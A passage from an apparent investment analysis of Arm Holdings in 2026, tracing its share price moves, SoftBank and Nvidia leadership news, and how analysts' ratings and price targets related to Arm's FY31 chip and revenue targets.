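The first large drop came on 23 June, when Arm's shares were down 10% in afternoon trading, at about $367, during a sell-off in chip and AI shares that began in South Korea. Moadel found no cause specific to Arm. Google's stock page showed $224.89 in late July, about half the June record, and Google Finance's *Arm Holdings PLC* showed $250.72 on 20 August.

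On 21 September, the shares rose as much as 16.8% to $322, one of the few later moves clearly linked to the chip forecast. Insider Monkey's *Arm Holdings (ARM) Soars 17% on Ambitious $2B Revenue Goal* attributed the rise to a goal of $2 billion in revenue, but Arm had already been talking about $2 billion of demand since May. Investors may have taken the September remarks as a firmer promise, or the rise may have come more from a recovery already in its fifth day.

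Arm's and AMD's shares both fell about 5% in mid-October. According to a headline on M1, an investing platform, the causes were a chip sell-off and a Delaware jury's verdict in Arm's dispute with Qualcomm. The verdict concerns Arm's licensing business, so it matters more to the $10 billion IP target than to chip sales.

### November's results, SoftBank and Nvidia

The shares fell 12% after Arm's results of 4 November because of weak smartphone royalties, according to a headline on Roic's *Arm Holdings plc* page. As in May, good news about the chip didn't hold the price up. Stock Analysis' *Arm Holdings plc (ARM)* notes that Arm had failed to ease fears about phones. Roic's headlines also mention a sell-off in AI shares after the US midterm elections, which probably made the fall worse.

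Investors had good reason to care about royalties, since more than half of the $9 earnings target depends on the IP business. But the high memory prices that caused the shortfall could ease long before FY31, so the results were weaker evidence about FY31 than about the year ahead.

Concern about Arm's leadership followed. Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and a day later the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's board had approached Haas as a possible successor, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia approaches Arm CEO Haas as employees seek Huang's return, reports say* (2026). wallstreetONLINE's *Arm Holdings* (2026) reported that Arm's shares fell more than 7% at one point on 16 November, the next trading day. Losing Haas would have somewhat affected Arm's chances of meeting the targets, since he had championed the move into chips, and a rival would have gained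 someone who knew Arm's plans and customers.

The worst day was 20 November, when Arm fell 14.1% to $152.20, 3% below its close on 25 March and 66% below the June high. AktienCheck's *Arm Aktie* (2026) attributes the fall to a sell-off across the chip industry, financing risks at SoftBank and uncertainty over Haas. The day before, Moadel had reported profit-taking in technology shares around the stock market debut of the AI company Anthropic. By then investors were selling some of the most successful AI companies as well as the doubtful ones. Nvidia had lost 32% in a month despite doubling its revenue, while Arm had lost 21%.

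SoftBank's shares had fallen 14.5% in Tokyo a few hours before trading in Arm opened in New York, according to International Business Times' *SoftBank Loses 14.5% In Worst Day Since 2024* (2026). A fall in either company's share price can lower the other's. SoftBank owns most of Arm, so it is worth less when Arm falls. If SoftBank is short of money, it might have to sell some of its Arm shares, so other investors may want to sell theirs first.

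SoftBank had reported a quarterly loss of $7.1 billion that month and had put a total of $64.6 billion into OpenAI, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026). It had also signaled that it would slow its AI investments. Most of this concerns who owns Arm's shares, not how many chips Arm can sell. But SoftBank is also a large customer of Arm's, and would pay Arm less if it cut back on its own chip projects.

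Arm addressed the doubts about Haas's future on 23 November. He had signed a new agreement that runs through 2033, well past the end of FY31, and would also become vice chairman of SoftBank, according to TechPowerUp's *Arm CEO Rene Haas Affirms Long-Term Commitment to Lead Company's Next Phase*. Huang returned to Nvidia. But Arm's shares fell again on 24 November, and SoftBank's fell another 15% the next day along with chip shares across Asia. The sell-off in chip shares was probably a bigger cause of Arm's losses than the doubts about Haas.

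The price then recovered a little. EconoTimes' *Arm Holdings Shares Slide 6.01% as Close Falls Below Short-Term Averages* (2026), published on 4 December, puts it at $166.85 after another 6% fall. That was 6% above the close on 25 March and 24% above the price before the announcement.

### Why the price doesn't settle whether the targets are plausible

If the share price were a good measure of Arm's chances of meeting its chip target, investors' estimates of those chances would have changed drastically. The table shows how much of each closing price is left for chips after subtracting the value of the IP business, assuming that the IP business earns its full $6 a share in FY31 and that investors want a return of 12% a year and will pay 40 times earnings in 2031.

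| Date in 2026 | Share price | Market value | Implied chip profit, as a share of Arm's $3 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | $134.96 | $143 billion | about 0% |
| 25 March | $157.07 | $166 billion | 31% |
| 30 March | $136.96 | $145 billion | 1% |
| 18 June | $439.46 | $466 billion | 430% |
| 20 August | $250.72 | $266 billion | 152% |
| 20 November | $152.20 | $161 billion | 8% |
| Early December | $166.85 | $177 billion | 27% |

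Arm's chip business became more credible between June and November, as it received purchase orders, secured more supply and kept to its schedule. Yet the implied profit fell from more than four times the target to almost nothing over the same period. The implied profit then more than tripled in two weeks without comparable news about the chip.

Most of these swings must come from the assumptions that the table holds fixed. If investors become nervous about AI shares and expect to pay 30 times earnings in 2031 instead of 40, Arm's value falls by a quarter, even with no change in forecasts of its chip sales. A change in the return investors want has a similar effect, and it matters more for Arm than for most companies because so much of Arm's expected profit is years away.

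A share price can also be reasonable when the company is unlikely to meet its target. Suppose there was a 10% chance that chips would earn the full $3 a share in FY31, a 30% chance of $1.50, a 30% chance of 75 cents and a 30% chance of nothing. The average is just under $1, about 32% of the target. At 40 times earnings and a 12% return, that is worth $22 a share in March 2026, the amount Arm gained. Investors could therefore have been right to pay $157 even if they thought Arm had a 90% chance of missing its target.

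## How analysts judged the targets

By November 2026, analysts' average forecast for Arm's FY31 revenue was about $28 billion, above Arm's target of $25 billion. Bank of America was much more cautious in May, forecasting chip sales of $8 billion to $10 billion, compared with Arm's target of $15 billion. Most analysts recommended buying the shares throughout the year, but their advice depended mainly on the share price and on earnings well before FY31.

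### Ratings and price targets

Analysts at banks and brokerages publish a rating, and usually a price target, for each company they follow. Buy, Outperform and Overweight roughly mean that the analyst expects the shares to do better than the market or similar companies. Hold, Neutral, Market Perform and Equal-weight mean they should do about as well, and Sell, Underperform and Underweight mean they should do worse. An analyst can therefore expect a share to rise and still rate it Hold.

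A price target is the price an analyst expects the shares to reach, usually in about twelve months. Targets from March 2026 therefore apply to around March 2027, four years before FY31 ends. Analysts often calculate a target by multiplying a forecast of earnings in the next few years by a price-to-earnings ratio.

Miami Herald's *Bank of America resets Arm stock forecast after earnings* gives enough detail to reproduce one of these calculations. In May, Vivek Arya set a price target of $245, 69 times the earnings he expected in calendar 2028. He forecast earnings of $2.84 a share for FY28 and $3.77 for FY29. The first quarter of calendar 2028 falls in FY28 and the rest in FY29, so his forecasts imply about $3.54 for the calendar year. Multiplying that by 69 gives about $244.

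Chip sales in FY31 affect such a price target only through the earnings multiple, but the choice of multiple can change the target greatly. Arya noted that Arm's shares had traded at between 35 and 92 times earnings. With the same earnings forecast, those multiples would give targets of $124 and $326.

### The first reactions

The average price target was $155.68 on the morning after the announcement, according to Horner (2026), in *Arm Stock Gaps Higher After Unveiling First In-House Chip*. The shares were already trading slightly above that. Several analysts raised their targets within days:

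| Firm | Rating | Earlier target | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evercore | Outperform | $170 | $227 |
| Jefferies | Buy | $170 | $210 |
| Barclays | Overweight | $165 | $200 |
| RBC | Outperform | $130 | $175 |
| Raymond James | Outperform, up from Market Perform | none given | $166 |

Simon Leopold of Raymond James had wanted Arm to make chips since he began covering the company, but had doubted that SoftBank would allow it, according to Parameter. His upgrade was therefore a response to Arm's decision to sell chips as well as to the $15 billion forecast. Oninvest's *Arm shares soared 20%* reports that he expected the chips to bring good operating margins and faster growth. His price target was 23% above the previous day's close, but the shares briefly traded above it the day he published it.

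*Why Did Arm Stock Close 16% Higher Today?* (Shekhawat, 2026) reports that Tom O'Malley of Barclays thought the AGI CPU "plays to ARM's strength in energy efficiency". According to Parameter, Mark Lipacis of Evercore saw the chip as a realistic way for Arm to reach $15 billion, and Jefferies took the extra $15 billion into account when it raised its target.

RBC was also positive, but it warned that selling chips would lower Arm's gross margin and bring it into conflict with its licensees. In a note quoted in CMC Markets' *ARM Stock* (2026), Citi's analysts argued that shareholders should care about the amount of profit and not the percentage margin. They calculated that $15 billion of chip sales would add $7.5 billion of gross profit and $5 billion of operating profit. This is a good argument, but it assumes that Arm meets the sales target. Seaport Research Partners called the chip "risky,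 but a highly compelling opportunity".

Shortly before the launch, HSBC raised its rating on Arm from Reduce to Buy and its price target from $90 to $205, mainly because it expected server CPU royalties to reach about $4 billion by 2030, according to Rallies' *Arm Holdings Price Target Raised to $205*. That forecast supports Arm's royalty target more directly than its chip target. Ajmera reported that HSBC also expected server CPUs, counting both royalties and Arm's own chips, to overtake smartphones as Arm's largest source of revenue in FY29.

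Bank of America stayed Neutral with a price target of $140. Its analysts thought Arm's chip sales might take three to four years to build up, and they worried about falling smartphone royalties. Goldman Sachs had rated the shares Sell since December 2025, when it thought Arm had less to gain from AI than companies that make AI hardware (Kumaresan, 2025, *Why Did Goldman Sachs Downgrade Arm Holdings Stock?*). The AGI CPU made Arm a hardware company, which weakened this objection, but Goldman still rated the shares Sell in November.

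Morgan Stanley lowered its rating from Overweight to Equal-weight on 7 April but raised its price target from $135 to $150. Lee Simpson's team called the move into chips "strategically sound" but warned that "the commercial ramp will take time" (Gaur, 2026, *Arm stock falls as Morgan Stanley gives reality check on chip plans*). The bank also expected some licensees to try to rely less on Arm, though only gradually, because switching is expensive and there are few alternatives. It expected chip sales to put pressure on Arm's margins (Asuncion, 2026, *ARM Holdings Fell 8% This Week on OpenAI Demand Fears*).

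Morgan Stanley didn't recommend buying the shares, even though it expected earnings to double from $2.05 a share in 2027 to $4.16 in 2028 as chip sales grew. Gaur describes these as fiscal years, but they may be calendar years, because $4.16 is well above the $3 that Arm had indicated for FY28.

### What analysts expected Arm to sell

At first, analysts' published revenue forecasts included little of Arm's $15 billion target. TIKR's *Why Arm Holdings Stock Has a Case for 190% Upside* gave average forecasts of about $5.9 billion for FY27 and $7.6 billion for FY28. Arm itself expected only about $1 billion of chip sales across those two years.

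The market data service Stock Alarm has later averages that run to FY31. They don't separate chips from the IP business, but a rough split is possible. The second row of the table below assumes that IP revenue grows steadily from the $5.9 billion it is on course to reach in FY27 to Arm's target of $10 billion.

| Billions of dollars | FY27 | FY28 | FY29 | FY30 | FY31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue forecast | 6.1 | 8.4 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 28.0 |
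| IP business, if it meets its target | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Left for chips | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

Analysts appear to expect about $1.8 billion of chip sales by the end of FY28, close to the "up to $2 billion" that Arm talked about in November. Their average forecast for FY31 revenue is $28 billion. If they expect $10 billion of that from the IP business, about $18 billion is left for chips, a fifth more than Arm's target. If they expect less from IP, they must expect even more from chips. To reach $28 billion, Arm would have to grow 42% a year from FY26, which is even rarer for a company of its size than the 38% in Arm's own plan.

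This average may not be much of an independent check. Stock Alarm counts 17 revenue forecasts for FY31 but only 11 for FY30, although the number of forecasts normally falls for later years. The most likely explanation is that Arm published a target for FY31 and none for FY30, so more analysts had a figure to start from.

Analysts expected Arm to earn $10.05 a share in FY31, or about 36 cents for every $1 billion of revenue they forecast. Arm's targets of $9 a share and $25 billion in revenue give about the same ratio, so some analysts may have scaled up Arm's own model by about 12%.

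Stock Alarm also lists a lowest FY31 revenue forecast of $26.1 billion, but a formula probably produced this figure, so it isn't good evidence that every analyst was above Arm's target. In each of FY29, FY30 and FY31, the lowest revenue figure is 6.8% below the average and the highest is 7.2% above it. Real forecasts from different groups of analysts wouldn't have exactly the same spread three years in a row.

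### Market size and market share

Estimates from individual analysts show more disagreement:

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | AGI CPU sales in FY31 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | May | about $8 billion to $10 billion |
| Arm | March | about $15 billion |
| Average forecast, less $10 billion for the IP business | November | about $18 billion |
| Mizuho | June | about $20 billion |

Arya's estimate was low because he expected Arm to get only 5% to 7% of the market over time, compared with Arm's own figure of 15%. His estimate of $8 billion to $10 billion implies a market of around $150 billion, 50% larger than Arm forecast in March. In June, he raised his market estimate to $170 billion and kept his Neutral rating, according to SentiSense's *BofA Increases Price Target for AMD and ARM*. If Arm got 15% of a market that size, it would sell $25.5 billion of chips.

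He attributed the lower share to agreements that Meta, OpenAI and other important customers already have to buy CPUs from several companies. Arm may therefore win each customer but only part of its orders. This fits what Arm has disclosed, since its customers have confirmed that they will use the chip but not how many they will buy.

Arm's earnings would still grow a lot if Arya turned out to be right. Chip sales of $8 billion to $10 billion would reduce FY31 earnings from about $9 a share to between $6 and $7, if Arm met its other targets and didn't cut any costs. The lower figure is still about three times what Arm is on course to earn a share in FY27.

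In early April, Gaur reported that Mizuho expected revenue of $12 billion by FY31, without specifying whether this was for chips or the whole company. Two months later, Mizuho expected about $20 billion from the AGI CPU alone. Parameter links the higher figure to announcements at the Computex trade show in Taiwan and to Arm's work with Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These developments are relevant, but neither Oracle nor ByteDance had published an order large enough to justify billions of dollars of extra sales in FY31.

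Mizuho also thought Arm might announce an AI accelerator priced at more than $15,000, about ten times the price of the AGI CPU. This implies that the AGI CPU costs around $1,500. At that price, Arm would have to sell about 13 million chips to reach $20 billion in revenue, though its later chips should cost more.

Futurum, which advises technology companies and doesn't rate shares, gave an estimate of the market's size that was close to Arm's. It expected the data center CPU market to reach $76.6 billion in 2029, with growth of about 35%. Another year at that rate would bring it to $103 billion. In *Arm Q4 FY 2026*, Futurum's semiconductor analyst sees a "credible path" for Arm to improve its mix of revenue and its influence in AI data centers if it can increase supply (Burke, 2026). That assessment is encouraging but doesn't endorse the $15 billion figure. Futurum discloses that it has worked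 for many technology companies, including some that the article mentions.

### Why believing the targets doesn't mean buying the shares

Suppose an analyst was certain that Arm would earn $9 a share in FY31 and that its shares would then trade at 40 times earnings, or $360. Anyone who bought at the record close of $439.46 on 18 June would lose 18% by March 2031, even though Arm met its target. At the early December price of $166.85, the same forecast would imply a return of more than 19% a year. The analyst should therefore recommend selling in June and buying in December, without changing any assumption about Arm's business.

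New Street Research repeated its Neutral rating on Arm on 18 June (Byerly, 2026, *New Street Research Reaffirms Neutral Rating for ARM (NASDAQ:ARM)*). According to Khan, who writes for Barchart, the firm upgraded the shares to Buy after Arm's July results, when the share price had fallen by almost half.

HSBC downgraded Arm from Buy to Hold on 14 July, also partly because of the share price. Its analyst, Frank Lee, raised his target to $315, more than 10% above the share price, and pointed to "foundry capacity bottlenecks", meaning contract chipmakers such as TSMC couldn't make enough chips. Webull's *This Analyst Just Downgraded ARM Stock. Here's Why* (2026) reports that he thought the shares had risen too far ahead of Arm's near-term results. He also argued that the price already reflected much of the long-term benefit from AI, according to EconoTimes' *Arm Stock Falls After HSBC Downgrade,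 Citing Limited Near-Term AI Upside* (2026). KeyBanc kept its Overweight rating the same day.

Two weeks later, HSBC cut its target to $230 because it was unsure about manufacturing capacity. JPMorgan looked at the same results and raised its target to $255 because it thought the case for the AGI CPU was getting stronger.

### The November cuts

Several firms lowered their price targets for Arm after its results of 4 November, in which royalties fell well short of forecasts. AktienCheck gives the new targets of Barclays, Piper Sandler, TD Cowen and Goldman Sachs. Walen (2026) reports in *Investment Analysts’ Weekly Ratings Changes for ARM (ARM)* that RBC cut its target from $340. The other new targets come from Stock Alarm, whose list contains some errors.

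The last column shows how much the targets differ in what they imply about FY31. It gives the price-to-earnings multiple at which the shares would have to trade in March 2031 for an investor who buys at the target price in November 2027 to earn 12% a year. The calculation assumes that Arm earns the $10.05 a share that analysts expect for FY31.

| Firm | Rating | Earlier target | November target | Multiple needed in 2031 |
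|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Overweight | $360 | $325 | 48 |
| RBC | Outperform | $340 | $300 | 44 |
| Piper Sandler | Overweight | $320 | $270 | 39 |
| Needham | Buy | $400 | $255 | 37 |
| TD Cowen | Buy | $350 | $250 | 37 |
| HSBC | Hold | $230 | $215 | 31 |
| Goldman Sachs | Sell | $160 | $160 | 23 |

The highest price target is twice the lowest, but a disagreement about the earnings multiple could explain the whole difference. Goldman's analysts could accept Arm's targets in full and still arrive at $160 if they expected the shares to trade at 23 times earnings in 2031, which is not especially low for a large company whose fastest growth is over. They may well, however, expect lower chip sales than Barclays' analysts do.

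Goldman's published reasons concerned the near future. 羅 reports that Goldman was pleased with Arm's licence revenue but disappointed by its royalties, and expected the shares to stay within a range. Goldman thought investors would next look at the supply of AGI CPUs, signs of a recovery in smartphones and the outlook for FY27 royalties. Only the supply of AGI CPUs has much to do with the $15 billion target.

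The bullish firms cut their price targets just as Arm was becoming more confident about its chip sales. Weak phone royalties can justify a lower price target for 2027, even if they matter less to FY31, because they reduce the earnings that analysts multiply to set the target.

### How far to trust the analysts

Analysts' price targets for Arm mostly followed its share price. In *ARM Stock Is Up 240% in 2026*, Estrada (2026) gives an average target 38% below the share price in early June. MarketBeat had found a smaller gap in May.

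| Date in 2026 | Share price | Average target | Target compared with price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | $156 | $156 | equal | Horner |
| 29 April | $202 | about $170 | 16% below | Asuncion |
| 6 May | about $222 | $178 | 20% below | MarketBeat |
| 5 June | $393 | $245 | 38% below | Estrada |
| After July's results | about $244 | $317 | 30% above | Khan |

Arm's share price rose about 150% between March and early June, while analysts' average price target rose 57%. The price then fell 38%, but the average target rose another 30% because many analysts had only just adjusted their targets to the earlier rise. Much of the 30% gap between the price and the average target in summer came from this delay, though investors could easily have taken it as a judgment about Arm's prospects.

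Some individual changes were even larger. Mizuho raised its price target from $255 on 6 May to $500 on 3 June. UBS raised its target from $175 in early April to $470 by July, then lowered it (Ryder, 2026, *Recent Investment Analysts’ Ratings Changes for ARM (ARM)*). Analysts got good news about CPU demand in those months, but Arm didn't change its FY31 targets.

Ratings changed much less than the share price did. In early June, Estrada counted 28 of 39 analysts recommending the shares and only one advising investors to sell, although the average target implied a large loss. By November, the count was 18 Buy, seven Hold and one Sell. Almost no analysts rated the shares Sell at either $393 or $152, so the ratings give investors little help in deciding what Arm is worth.

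Goldman, the only sceptic, has a mixed record. When it downgraded Arm in December 2025, it set a one-year target of $120. Almost a year later the shares were at $166.85, 39% above that target, after trading above $450 in between. They fell below Goldman's newer $160 target in November, but chip stocks were falling across the industry at the time.

Analysts also tend to be too optimistic about distant years. Chan and colleagues' 2003 study of growth rates found that analysts' long-term growth forecasts were too high and did little to help predict actual growth. This is a reason to discount the $28 billion average, especially since it starts from a target set by Arm's own management.

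Banks can also have business reasons to be positive. Barclays, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Mizuho led Arm's 2023 IPO. SoftBank has borrowed heavily against its Arm shares. Simply Wall St, an investment research site, cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that SoftBank was negotiating another such loan of $5 billion, which would bring the total to $18.5 billion. These loans are safer for the lenders when Arm's share price is high, and banks also compete for SoftBank's future business.

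These ties don't explain the ratings well. Among the four banks that led the flotation, Mizuho had the highest chip forecast and Barclays had one of the highest targets in November, but Goldman advised investors to sell. Bank of America's lower forecast deserves more attention than any price target because it covers FY31 directly and is based on a reason that investors can check against future orders from Meta and OpenAI.
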